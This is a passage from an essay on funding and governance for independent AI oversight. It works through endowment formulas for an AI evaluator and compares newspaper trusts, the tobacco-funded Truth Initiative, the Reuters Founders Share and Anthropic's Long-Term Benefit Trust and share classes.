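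An AI evaluator could adapt this fairly directly. A scientific academy, a consumer organisation, an association of insurers and a panel of retired judges might each nominate one or two members of the committee, with no group holding a majority. Developers would have at most a small minority of places, and I think none would be better, because they already have many other ways to make their views known. The deed would also need rules about the trustees. It could bar anyone who holds shares in a developer or has recently worked for one, limit each trustee to a single fixed term, and allow removal only for stated reasons such as misconduct.

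Under this design, outside bodies may treat nominations as a chore, or nominate distinguished people who know little about AI and so depend on the evaluator's managers to explain it, much as the Scott trustees once depended on Laurence Scott. The academy may take research grants from an AI developer, and the insurers may have one as a client. A thirteen-member committee to choose fourteen trustees would also be far too large for an evaluator with thirty staff. Five trustees, nominated by three or four bodies that agree to publish their ties to the industry, would be closer to the right size.

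## Investment income: how large an endowment an AI evaluator would need

Even the best trustees can do little for an evaluator if they have no money to give it. The Scott Trust's accounts detail how much of the *Guardian*'s money comes from investments and how much from other sources.

### What the endowment pays for at the *Guardian*

Most of the endowment, which dates from mid-2008, came from selling businesses. Guardian Media Group sold about half of Auto Trader's parent company in 2007 and the rest to the private-equity firm Apax in 2014 for roughly £600 million.

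Readers and advertisers cover most of the Guardian's costs, and the Scott Trust's endowment makes up the shortfall. The endowment has never paid for the whole newspaper. The sums in this table come from the trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to March 2025, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £257.8m | £275.9m |
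| Cash shortfall of the newspaper business | £36.5m | £24.3m |
| Endowment at the end of the year | £1,274.9m | £1,246.3m |
| Shortfall as a share of revenue and shortfall combined | 12% | 8% |
| Shortfall as a share of the endowment | 2.9% | 1.9% |

Print and online readers together supplied nearly two-thirds of the revenue in 2024/25, and advertisers supplied about a quarter. The *Guardian* depends even more on readers in the United States, where their donations make up 70.7% of revenue, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Ponsford (2026) reports in *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation* that the paper had 1.4 million regular online supporters by March 2026, and that the shortfall shrank again in 2025/26 while the endowment grew by £100 million to £1.35 billion.

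The adjusted shortfall in the table leaves out some costs. The group's cash flow statement, excluding purchases and sales of investments, shows a net outflow of £47.5 million in 2023/24 and £34.6 million in 2024/25, which raises the spending rate to 3.7% and 2.8% respectively. By either measure, the Trust can spend a small share of its endowment each year because more than a million other people pay most of the costs.

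Some of the shortfall is also deliberate. The Trust wants revenue to cover the paper's ordinary running costs, but not what it calls strategic investments, such as a new recipe app. It is also paying for a multi-year programme to make the paper more digital and global, which will create about 55 jobs (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian to create 55 jobs in digital and global push*). If the endowment's investments did badly, the Trust could postpone some of this spending without sacking reporters.

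About ten years ago, the *Guardian* was spending £85 million a year more than it earned. The Trust's chairman writes in the Guardian's *Annual report 2024/25* (2025) that the paper "might not exist" in its present form if that had continued. Even today's much larger endowment could not cover an £85 million shortfall indefinitely. The shortfall would take 6.8% of the fund in the first year, and the fund has earned only 6.3% a year over the past decade, before allowing for inflation. The paper recovered mostly through new income. Online reader revenue grew from almost nothing to £125 million a year in a decade, the editor, Katharine Viner, said in a speech reported in *Viner says Guardian has seen decade of booming foreign and reader revenue* (Tobitt, 2026).

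### The size of a permanent fund

An evaluator with no income from readers or advertisers can fund itself permanently from an endowment only if the endowment grows as fast as the evaluator's budget.

Let E be the size of the fund today, B next year's budget, r the yearly return after investment costs, and g the yearly growth of the budget. Over the first year the fund grows to E(1 + r), and the evaluator then takes out B. What remains must equal E(1 + g), so that the fund has grown by the same proportion as the budget it will have to meet the year after. Setting the two equal and solving for E gives

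E = B / (r − g)

The spending rate is the annual budget B divided by the endowment E, and it equals the investment return r minus the growth rate of costs g. If investments earn 7% a year and costs rise by 3%, the evaluator can spend 4% of the fund each year.

With a budget of $30 million and a return of 7%, the answer depends heavily on how fast costs grow.

| Yearly growth of the budget | Permanent fund needed |
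|---|---|
| 0% | $429 million |
| 3% | $750 million |
| 5% | $1.5 billion |
| 6% | $3 billion |
| 7% or more | No fund is large enough |

The same reasoning explains the last row. If costs grow as fast as the investments, the evaluator must reinvest the entire return to keep up and has nothing left to spend.

A return of 7% is somewhat optimistic compared with what the Scott Trust has earned. According to the Scott Trust Endowment's *Performance Report 2024/25*, the fund aims to earn five percentage points more than inflation over the long term. That target came to 8.2% a year over the ten years to March 2025, which implies inflation of about 3.2%. The fund actually earned 6.3% a year, or about 3.1 points above inflation. To support a $30 million budget that rises with inflation, an evaluator would need $600 million if it earned the target return, but $968 million if it earned what the Scott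 Trust did.

A fund earning 3.1 points above inflation can spend about 3.1% a year and keep its purchasing power. By its adjusted measure, the *Guardian*'s Trust spent less than that in both 2023/24 and 2024/25. By the wider measure, it spent more in the first year and slightly less in the second.

### Applying the formula to real evaluators

A budget of $30 million would pay for 50 people, assuming each costs $600,000 in salary, computing, office space and legal fees. METR probably has no more than 50 staff, so $30 million is a plausible budget for a large non-profit evaluator, though the assumed cost per person could easily be wrong by a third in either direction.

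Taxpayers give the UK's AI Security Institute £66 million a year. A permanent endowment would need £1.65 billion to replace that funding if investments earned 7% a year and costs rose by 3%, leaving 4% to spend. At that rate, the *Guardian*'s entire endowment would yield £54 million a year, £12 million too little.

If Epoch AI's $22.7 million grant were invested permanently, it would provide about $900,000 in the first year, enough for one or two people on the assumption above. This small income is probably the main reason evaluators with urgent work spend what they receive.

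An evaluator would also have to decide what to include in its budget, B. METR, for example, now gets model access and tokens free from developers. If its endowment didn't cover these, its staff would still depend on the developers for their tools. An endowment would protect an evaluator from that dependence only if B included computing at the price an ordinary customer pays.

### When costs grow faster than investments

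AI evaluators cannot safely assume that their costs will rise by 3% a year. They compete for staff with AI developers, whose pay is rising. Their computing bills could rise or fall, because the price of a given amount of AI work tends to fall, but newer models can carry out longer tasks, so testing them thoroughly takes much more work.

Suppose an evaluator spends $20 million a year on people, rising by 8% a year, and $10 million on computing, rising by 30% a year. (Both rates are invented.) The whole budget grows by about 15% in the first year. After five years, the evaluator spends more on computing than on people, and its budget is growing by 20% a year. The budget's growth rate rises as the fastest-growing cost becomes a larger share of the total, so the founders can't assume a constant rate.

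No organisation's costs can outpace investment returns forever, since eventually it would spend more than the whole economy produces. But they could easily do so for ten years, and a permanent fund has no formula for that. An evaluator can instead ask how much money it needs to last a fixed number of years, T. The fund then only has to cover a limited list of budgets, and it can spend its capital as well as its returns:

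E = B × [1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^T] / (r − g)

This works when g is larger than r, because the numerator and denominator are then both negative. If g equals r, the denominator is zero, and E is BT / (1 + r) instead. For the same $30 million budget and 7% return, the formula gives these amounts.

| Yearly growth of the budget | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $130m | $238m | $400m | $750m |
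| 10% | $148m | $319m | $739m | Impossible |
| 20% | $179m | $496m | $2,056m | Impossible |

The growth rate of costs has little effect on the endowment needed for five years. An evaluator planning for 20% growth would need only $49 million more than one planning for 3%. For twenty years, it would need over $1.6 billion more. Founders who don't know how fast costs will rise can therefore plan fairly well for five years and roughly for ten, but not really for twenty.

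At 20% growth, the evaluator's budget would reach about $155 million in the tenth year, five times its starting budget. A donor might reasonably ask whether the evaluator should grow that much or accept a smaller role as testing becomes more expensive. If trustees held the budget's growth to 10%, $319 million would last the ten years, but the evaluator would be falling behind the developers it was supposed to check.

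### What happens when markets fall

The formulas assume the same return every year, but a fund's returns vary. The Scott Trust Endowment averaged 6.3% a year over ten years but only 1.5% a year over the last three of them. The benchmark for its mix of investments returned 5 percentage points a year more over those three years, so the endowment's choice of investments, as well as the market, contributed to the weak result. In 2024/25, the share funds it had chosen were the largest underperformers.

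A bad year does the most damage early in a fund's life. If a market fall cut the $750 million fund from the first table by 25% in its first year, and the fund then paid out $30 million, it would have $532.5 million left. If the evaluator kept to its spending plan, with costs rising 3% a year and investments returning 7% again, the money would run out after about 31 more years. To make the fund permanent again, the evaluator would have to cut the next year's budget by nearly a third, from the planned $30.9 million to $21.3 million.

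Universities and foundations soften such cuts with smoothing rules, which base spending partly on past fund values or past spending. One common rule pays a fixed percentage of the fund's average value over three years. Another, which Yale University made well known, bases most of each year's payment on the previous year's payment, adjusted for inflation, and only a small part on the fund's current value. If the $750 million fund had been worth $728 million a year earlier, the rules would give these budgets for the year after the fall.

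| Rule | Next year's budget |
|---|---|
| Planned before the fall | $30.9m |
| 4% of current value | $21.3m |
| 4% of the average of the last three year-end values | $26.8m |
| 80% last year's budget plus 3%, and 20% based on 4% of current value | $29.0m |

Smoothing its spending gives the evaluator time to cut back without abandoning a test halfway through. But it doesn't replace the lost money, and taking more from a depleted fund leaves less for later, so the evaluator will still have to make the cuts eventually if markets don't recover.

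A fixed spending rule can also protect an evaluator from its own trustees. The Scott Trust has no such published formula. Its board approves the *Guardian*'s budget each year and so decides how large a shortfall to allow. An evaluator's trustees, given the same discretion, could trim its budget after an awkward report and blame the markets. This would be harder to do quietly if the deed set the payment by formula and required the trustees to publish their reasons for departing from it. The drawback is that a formula written in advance would not account for a sudden doubling in the cost of testing.

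An endowment may also hold investments it can't sell in time to pay an evaluator's bills, such as a computing bill due next month. At the end of 2024, the Scott Trust Endowment had £276 million, more than a fifth of its total, in private equity and venture capital. These holdings had earned 14.4% a year over ten years, far more than the rest of the Endowment, but an investor usually can't sell them at short notice. The Endowment is the only outside investor in the first fund of Mercuri, a venture firm. Seven years into that fund's ten-year life, Mercuri had paid back £3.3 million and valued the remaining stake at £55.1 million.

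A slump in AI companies could also shrink an AI evaluator's endowment, because an ordinary index fund holds many technology shares. The same slump could make donors who had grown rich from AI poorer. A fund with most of its money in one company's shares would be even more exposed. Evaluators might then lose income in the same years that developers were short of money and most tempted to cut corners on safety. Holding more government bonds would reduce this risk, but it would also lower the return, r, and so increase the fund required. At a return of 4% instead of 7%, ten years of 20% growth would require a fund of $597 million instead of $496 million.

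### Permanent or fixed-life?

A permanent fund suits a purpose that will last as long as the institution. The *Guardian* has existed for more than two centuries, and its owners reasonably expect people to want newspapers, or something like them, for a long time. An AI evaluator founded now is much less certain to be needed in its present form in 2060. By then, other bodies may have taken over its work, governments may be paying for it, or AI may have changed so much that nobody would design the organisation the same way.

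Making a fund permanent also greatly reduces what it can spend at first. If costs rise by 3% a year, a $750 million fund can provide $30 million in its first year if it must last forever, or about $95 million if it must last only ten years. Anyone who believes the next decade will settle whether advanced AI is safe should find it hard to justify saving two-thirds of that money for later decades. There is a better case for saving it if the dangers are expected to grow slowly, or if it seems doubtful that anyone would pay for independent testing after the first fund closed.

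Large charities sometimes plan to spend all their money and close. The Atlantic Philanthropies, founded by the duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney, closed in 2020 after giving away about $8 billion. Atlantic made grants to other organisations, which could continue after it closed, but an evaluator employs its own testers and would have to dismiss them when its money ran out.

The main weakness of a fixed-life fund is that it protects an evaluator's independence less as the money runs out. An evaluator with a ten-year fund can ignore what developers think of it in year two, but by year nine its managers will be looking for new money and its staff for new jobs, and developers will be among the obvious sources of both. The pressure is the same as in the last months of a three-year grant, though it arrives much later. If the original donor is a developer, the evaluator may spend years hoping for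 a second payment, as Meta's Oversight Board has had to do with the trust Meta set up for it.

Trustees could reduce the pressure by settling the question early. The deed might require them to decide by the end of year six, with four years of funding left, whether to close, raise more money or merge with another body. It could also reserve enough money to publish unfinished work and give staff generous severance pay if the evaluator closed, so that staff would have less need to please future employers.

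An evaluator with $500 million could also combine a permanent fund with temporary spending. It could put $125 million into the permanent fund, which would provide $5 million a year, rising by 3% a year. The other $375 million could pay for ten years of testing, starting at about $23 million a year and growing by 20% a year. After that the evaluator would shrink drastically, but it would still have enough permanent staff to criticise what developers published and to apply for money without being desperate for it. This seems better than a small permanent fund alone, which would leave the evaluator with too little money for its work from the start.

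### Where the capital could come from

An evaluator could save up for an endowment, but setting aside $10 million a year at a 7% return would take 27 years to reach $750 million. By then, the budget the endowment was meant to support would have more than doubled. If the evaluator built a profitable testing product to save faster, its most likely customers would be AI developers.

The endowment could otherwise come from a very large gift, a one-off government payment, or money that developers have to pay. A gift leaves the evaluator dependent on the donor's wealth at least until the money arrives. A government payment needs political support only once, rather than every year as an annual budget does. But finance ministries rarely like to hand over decades of funding in advance, and a later government could still change the law under which the evaluator operates.

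Making an industry pay for its critics may sound far-fetched, but American states did it to the tobacco companies.

### The American Legacy Foundation

In November 1998 the four largest cigarette makers settled lawsuits brought by 46 American states over the cost of treating smokers. The Master Settlement Agreement also required the companies to pay for a new national foundation to discourage young people from smoking. The foundation began work in 1999 as the American Legacy Foundation and changed its name to Truth Initiative in 2015.

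Under the agreement, the companies paid the foundation $25 million a year for ten years towards its general work. They also paid $1.45 billion into its public education fund, with $250 million in 1999 and $300 million in each of the next four years. The companies divided these payments according to market share, and a company that disliked an advertisement could not reduce its payment.

The companies did not choose the board either. Associations representing state attorneys general, governors and state legislators each picked two directors from their own members, and those six chose five more, mostly health experts. The foundation was therefore unusually independent financially for a body funded by the industry it criticised.

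After 2003, the companies had to keep paying the foundation $300 million a year only if the manufacturers that had joined the settlement held at least 99.05% of the American cigarette market. Smaller companies outside the settlement had been winning customers with cheaper brands, so the participating manufacturers' share fell below the threshold and these payments stopped. The foundation could lose this income without anyone punishing it, because the contract tied the payments to a market share that was unrelated to its work and that it couldn't influence. It had invested part of the early money and came to rely on those investments.

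An AI evaluator might be offered similar terms, such as payments that continue only while the contributing developers hold a certain share of the market. New AI companies can overtake old ones quickly, so those payments could stop within a few years. Fixed payments over a fixed period would be safer, and the evaluator should leave any conditional payments out of its budget.

The companies had also obtained a limit on what the foundation could say. It could use the education fund to tell people about the addictiveness, health effects and social costs of tobacco, but not for any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person or company. The foundation's "truth" advertisements were aggressive and often funny. In one radio spot, a man telephoned the cigarette maker Lorillard and offered to sell it dog urine, saying that urine and cigarettes both contain urea.

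Lorillard threatened to sue, saying that the campaign broke the agreement. In February 2002 the foundation asked a Delaware court to rule that its advertisements were lawful, and Lorillard brought its own claim days later. The foundation won in Delaware's Court of Chancery in 2005 and in the state's Supreme Court in 2006. The judges gave "vilification" and "personal attack" their dictionary meanings and found that the advertisements, though mocking, fit neither definition.

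The foundation kept its money and its right to run mocking advertisements, but it had to defend both for more than four years, which it could afford because it had already received well over a billion dollars. An evaluator with thirty staff might have withdrawn the advertisement after the first letter from Lorillard's lawyers. A developer asked to help endow an evaluator would probably want a similar clause, perhaps one requiring reports to be "fair" or "constructive", and the founders might accept it as harmless. They would do better to refuse it, or at least limit it to false statements of fact, and to set aside part of the endowment for legal costs before anyone sues.

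## Special shares and independent directors inside a commercial company

An endowment can pay evaluators outside an AI developer, but it does little for the people who check safety from inside, because the company still employs them. Several news companies tried to protect insiders by giving a separate body one or two powers, typically a veto over takeovers or over the dismissal of an editor. Shareholders kept their dividends and could sell their shares when they liked.

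The power to block certain changes at a company often comes from a special share, which carries a particular right but little or no claim on profit. The company's charter, which sets out its shareholders' rights, can forbid those changes unless the holder of that share agrees. Other companies have used a contract, or conditions that a government attached to a sale, to give the power to independent directors or a committee. The value of this power depends on what triggers it, who can waive or amend it, and who can enforce it if the company ignores it.

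### The Reuters Founders Share

British newspapers owned the news agency Reuters for much of the twentieth century. In 1941 they agreed on what are now called the Trust Principles. Two of the five principles require that Reuters never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction, and that it preserve its integrity, independence and freedom from bias. The other three require it to supply reliable news to its customers, consider interests outside the media, and develop the business enough to stay among the leading news agencies.

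In 1984 the newspapers that owned Reuters wanted to sell shares to the public, which would normally let anyone with enough money buy control. Reuters therefore limited each holder to less than 15% of the shares. It also issued a single Founders Share to a company run by its trustees. In ordinary years the share had no effect on shareholders' votes. But if the trustees believed that someone was trying to take control, defined as 30% of the votes, they could use the share to cast enough votes to pass or defeat any resolution.

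Suppose Reuters had 1,000 million votes and a bidder and its allies held 600 million of them. The bidder would win an ordinary vote by 600 million to 400 million. The Founders Share could then cast another 201 million votes against the bidder, enough to defeat it, and could cast more if the bidder bought more shares. The trustees didn't need a judge to use this power, because they could outvote the bidder at the meeting. They could also waive it, since nobody could change the protections without their consent.

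In 2007 the Canadian company Thomson offered to buy Reuters. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, would own about 53% of the combined business, more than three times the limit. The trustees agreed to the deal and made an exception for Woodbridge that lasts only as long as the Thomson family controls it. In return, Woodbridge promised to support the Trust Principles and to vote as the trustees directed on anything they judged to threaten those principles. The merger went through in April 2008.

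The trustees' chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, defended the exception by arguing that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters were too weak to survive alone. The merger made Reuters large enough to compete with Bloomberg and extended the principles to the whole of Thomson Reuters. The Thomson family had owned *The Times* from the 1960s until 1981 and was known for leaving its editors alone. The Founders Share can still be used against any other buyer, and if the family never sells, that is also a fairly good defence against a hostile bid.

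The argument that the trustees gave up the protection begins with the first principle, which rules out control by any one interest, even a benign one. Reuters had lost heavily in 2002 but was profitable again by 2007, so the trustees did not need to accept Thomson to avoid bankruptcy. The exception for Woodbridge also changed the kind of protection they had. Anyone can check whether a shareholder has reached 15%, but whether a majority owner's plan "threatens the principles" is a matter of opinion, and the trustees would have to form that opinion against the people who control the company. The casting votes are effective against outsiders, but against Woodbridge the trustees rely on a promise, and they would probably have to go to court if the family broke it.

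The trustees kept a veto for extreme cases but gave up the guarantee that no owner would be strong enough to make them need it. This may have been a good bargain, since Reuters has continued to do serious reporting under the family. But an AI company that copied the Founders Share would have to expect the same request. In a difficult year, a large investor would make a plausible case that the company needed its money, and the trustees would have to decide whether a safety rule is worth much inside a company that is falling behind.

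### Rupert Murdoch's promises to *The Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*

In 1981 the Thomson family's company sold *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* to Rupert Murdoch's News International, which already owned two large British papers. The deal needed the consent of the trade secretary, John Biffen, who gave it without a full competition inquiry, on conditions that Murdoch accepted. A majority of the independent directors on the board of the papers' holding company had to approve the appointment or dismissal of either paper's editor, and the independent directors also had to consent to the sale of either title. Editors would control their papers' political opinions and direct their journalists within an annual budget. Breaking the conditions was a criminal offence, but in practice enforcement depended on the government's willingness to act against the owner of several popular newspapers.

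Murdoch moved Harold Evans, the editor of *The Sunday Times*, to *The Times*. A year later, in March 1982, he asked Evans to resign. Evans refused for about a week, pointing out that only the independent directors could approve a dismissal, and then resigned with a financial settlement, so the directors never had to vote. They might well have sided with Murdoch anyway, because some of Evans's senior colleagues wanted a new editor and the paper was losing a lot of money.

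Evans complains in his 1983 memoir, *Good Times, Bad Times*, that he never received the annual budget on which the editor's freedom was supposed to rest. An editor who controls spending within a budget but doesn't know its size has to ask the owner about every foreign trip and new reporter. The directors had a say over who edited the paper, but not over the editor's budget.

They did use their power thirty years later. In December 2012 James Harding, who later founded Tortoise, stepped down as editor of *The Times* after learning that the owners wanted someone else. The independent directors declined to confirm the owners' choice, John Witherow, because they feared a merger of the two papers. Witherow was acting editor for most of 2013 until they approved him. Their veto delayed Witherow's appointment but did not keep Harding in the job.

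The conditions could be removed by ministers because a minister had set them. In 2019 the government relaxed them so that the two papers could share more journalists. In 2022 the culture secretary released the company from them altogether, at its request. They had lasted 41 years, which is long for a promise of this kind, but neither the directors nor the journalists could prevent their removal.

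Murdoch made a similar promise in 2007 when News Corporation bought Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, for about $5 billion. The Bancroft family controlled Dow Jones through shares with extra votes, and several family members worried about the paper's independence. News Corporation agreed to get approval from a five-member special committee before appointing or removing the *Journal*'s managing editor, its editorial page editor or the managing editor of Dow Jones's newswires. The committee filled its own vacancies. It could go to court and publish its objections in the *Journal*, so it had better means of enforcement than the directors in London. The company paid each member $100,000 a year.

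The managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned in April 2008, four months after the sale closed. He told the staff that the new owners should be able to choose their own editor. The committee complained that the company had told it only after the decision. But Brauchli had not asked for the committee's help, and it did not try to reverse his resignation. A few weeks later the committee approved the owners' candidate, Robert Thomson, who was already the *Journal*'s publisher and had edited *The Times* under Murdoch.

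In both companies, only dismissal triggered the protection, and the owner got a new editor because the old one resigned. A charter could instead treat any departure of a protected person as a trigger, require the independent directors to interview the person privately before the departure took effect, and withhold severance pay until the directors had published a short account of the reasons. These rules would make a quiet exit harder to arrange, but they would not help much if the person wanted to leave, as people usually do after their employer has made the job miserable for six months.

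### The *Toronto Star* and its voting trust

Joseph Atkinson, who ran the *Toronto Star* for almost fifty years, left the paper to a charitable foundation in 1948. Ontario's government, which the *Star* had often attacked, then passed a law barring charities from owning more than a tenth of a business. In 1958 the foundation's trustees bought the paper themselves for C$25.5 million and promised a court that they would run it by what became known as the Atkinson Principles, which commit it to causes such as social justice, civil liberties and the rights of working people.

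The trustees' families later sold shares in the parent company, Torstar, on the stock exchange, but those shares ordinarily carried no votes. Five families kept nearly all the voting shares and pooled them in a voting trust, which voted them as a block. While the block held together, the families could stop any takeover by refusing to sell, but they could also give up that protection by agreeing to sell.

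They did so in 2020, when advertising had collapsed and Torstar was worth a small fraction of its former value. The families agreed to sell to NordStar, a company owned by two businessmen, Jordan Bitove and Paul Rivett, which eventually paid about C$60 million. The buyers said they would uphold the Atkinson Principles.

The *Star* still publishes under those principles, so the promise has had some effect. But the principles now depend mostly on the owner's willingness to follow them. They did not stop the new owners from starting an online casino to help pay for journalism. They also gave readers and staff no say in 2022, when Bitove and Rivett fell out and went to court over the company, and Bitove ended up with the *Star*. In 2023 Torstar's chain of local papers sought protection from its creditors and cut about 600 jobs. The principles describe what the *Star* should stand for, but they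 do not commit anyone to spending a particular amount on it.

The Bancrofts had also protected their paper for decades with votes that outsiders could not buy, but they sold it when they received a high enough offer. A family's voting block protects a paper much as the Scott Trust's ownership protects the *Guardian*, except that the family can keep the money from a sale.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

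Early on, Anthropic created a special class of share, Class T, for its Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold. The trust has five trustees. Until recently, outsiders knew little about the terms. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the trust opaque days before Anthropic applied to list its shares on Nasdaq.

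That application, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of share. The details in the table come from it and from Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
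| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

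The founders hold 50.1% of the vote for every director the trust does not choose, and new shares cannot dilute it. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The founders' voting share lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain at the company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

Anthropic's trustees can choose directors as seats fall vacant and remove the ones they have chosen, without waiting for a triggering event. The Reuters trustees had to wait for somebody to attempt a takeover, and the Dow Jones committee had to wait for a change of editor. On paper, the trust's power is stronger than any of the newspaper bodies had, but the trust is responsible for using it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October 2026. The trust was entitled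 to fill four of the seven seats but had filled only three, because it had not yet replaced a director who resigned in May. For five months, this left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Even on a full board, the trust's directors outnumber the others by only four to three. If one of the four sided with management in a dispute about safety, management would win. The four also owe their duties to the company rather than to the trust. Because the company is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The trust can remove a director who gets that balance badly wrong, but it will usually find out after the vote.

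The Bilanz article describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but the trust would have to do so through its directors because the Class T share carries no general vote. According to loops, the company must notify the trust before certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or of most of the company's shares. Early notice matters a good deal. The committee at Dow Jones, for example, had a veto but learned of the resignation too late to use it.

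The trust was meant to make Anthropic's board more independent, but it has also unexpectedly exempted the company from one of the usual rules about independence. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which need not have an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published the day after the filing, notes that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

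### Who can change the trust, and who can enforce it

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until they gained the power to elect a board majority, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to rise as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. The account presents this last route as a "failsafe" in case the trustees behaved badly.

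*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the failsafe, arguing that outsiders could not tell how strong the trust was while the size of the majority needed to use the failsafe remained secret. If two big investors and the founders could form that majority, the trustees would keep their power only until they used it in a way those people disliked. The trust agreement is now public, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it among the documents Anthropic filed with its IPO application.

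The founders' share of the vote changes who could override the trustees. Outside investors will have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they can't form a large majority without the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The employees' role comes from their Class E shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. An employee who joins a rival loses those shares.

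Giving employees this role has some advantages. Many of them joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, they know far more about its models than a shareholder does, and the Class E shares give them no extra profit from their votes. But most also own ordinary shares or hope to, and they might lose a lot of money if the trust blocked a major release. The founders and employees are also the people whose work the trust is supposed to check. If the trustees opposed both groups in a safety dispute, the trustees would probably lose. They would have a better chance if the founders disagreed among themselves or if the pressure came from investors. The arrangement is therefore valuable for protecting the company's stated mission from investors, but it protects that mission much less from the company's own leaders.

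Employees have influence even without a vote, because no charter can prevent them from threatening to leave. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to do so.

If Anthropic refused to seat a director whom the trust had elected, the trust could sue in Delaware, where the company is registered, and as a shareholder it would have a strong case. Enforcement is harder if the trustees themselves neglect their duties. A charity in the United States usually answers to a state attorney general, and a family trust answers to beneficiaries who want their money. Anthropic's trust serves a purpose and has no such beneficiaries. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's lawyers as saying that the company can enforce the agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough of the company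 for long enough.

These enforcers are likely to act if the trustees harm the business, but they have much less reason to sue if the trustees are too lenient with it. Under Delaware law, anyone who holds at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over its directors' failure to balance profit against its stated purpose, so a pension fund or a rich critic could bring a case. But the courts give directors wide discretion over that balance, and a suit against the directors would not replace a passive trustee.

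The trust agreement could close part of this gap by letting an outside enforcer, such as a university, a consumer body or a state official, ask a court whether the trustees were doing their job. The enforcer would have no right to sit on the board or claim damages. Anthropic's founders might reasonably fear nuisance suits, but requiring the court to first find a serious case to answer would stop most of them.

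### The trustees' money and independence

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, was joining the trust, and wrote that the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors (Anthropic, 2026). A trustee who votes for directors likely to delay a product therefore has no shares that could lose value as a result. Indirect holdings would be harder to avoid. Reuters put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion, and once a company of that size lists its shares, most people with a pension will own a little of it.

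The Class T share has no economic rights, so it brings the trust no dividends. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, but no endowment or staff. The money for their fees and for any lawyers or technical advisers they hire must therefore come from outside the trust, most naturally from Anthropic. Companies routinely pay their independent directors, and a modest fixed fee is unlikely to sway a former central banker. The lack of staff is more serious, because five people with other jobs rely on the company's managers to explain its models. The Scott trustees, who nearly missed a merger in 1966, were in much the same position.

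A small endowment would help the trust. At a 4% spending rate, $100 million would provide $4 million a year, enough for six or seven analysts at the $600,000 assumed earlier for each evaluator. They could read internal safety reports, speak to staff and tell the trustees which questions to ask. If Anthropic gave the money once and irrevocably, in cash or a mixed portfolio instead of its own shares, it could not reduce the trust's income afterwards.

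Anthropic could easily afford this. In October 2026 it committed 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the expected valuation, to a new Public Benefit Fund. One per cent of that would permanently support an evaluator with a budget of $30 million a year, on the assumptions behind the earlier $750 million figure. But the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, according to *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), and is separate from the trust, so an overseer that received a grant from it would be taking money from the developer.

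Trustees' later careers are a more immediate concern than their fees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But holding no stock does less to keep trustees independent if they can resign and join the company, where executives normally receive plenty of it. A ban on working for the company for two or three years after leaving the trust would have little downside and would exclude hardly anyone, because people eminent enough to be trustees have other offers.

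The trustees elect their own successors and serve one-year terms, as loops notes, so a dissenter would need colleagues' support every year to stay on. A single term of five or six years would be safer.

The membership has drawn criticism too. In October 2026 the four serving trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks this group is well suited to general corporate governance but not to AI safety. That may be a little harsh on Stubbs, who advises the US government on technical questions of defence, and choosing sensible directors takes judgement about people as much as knowledge of AI. But to challenge the company on a technical claim, such as whether a model's safeguards were adequate, the trustees would need help from someone who did not work for it.

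### What a special share protects, and what it leaves to managers

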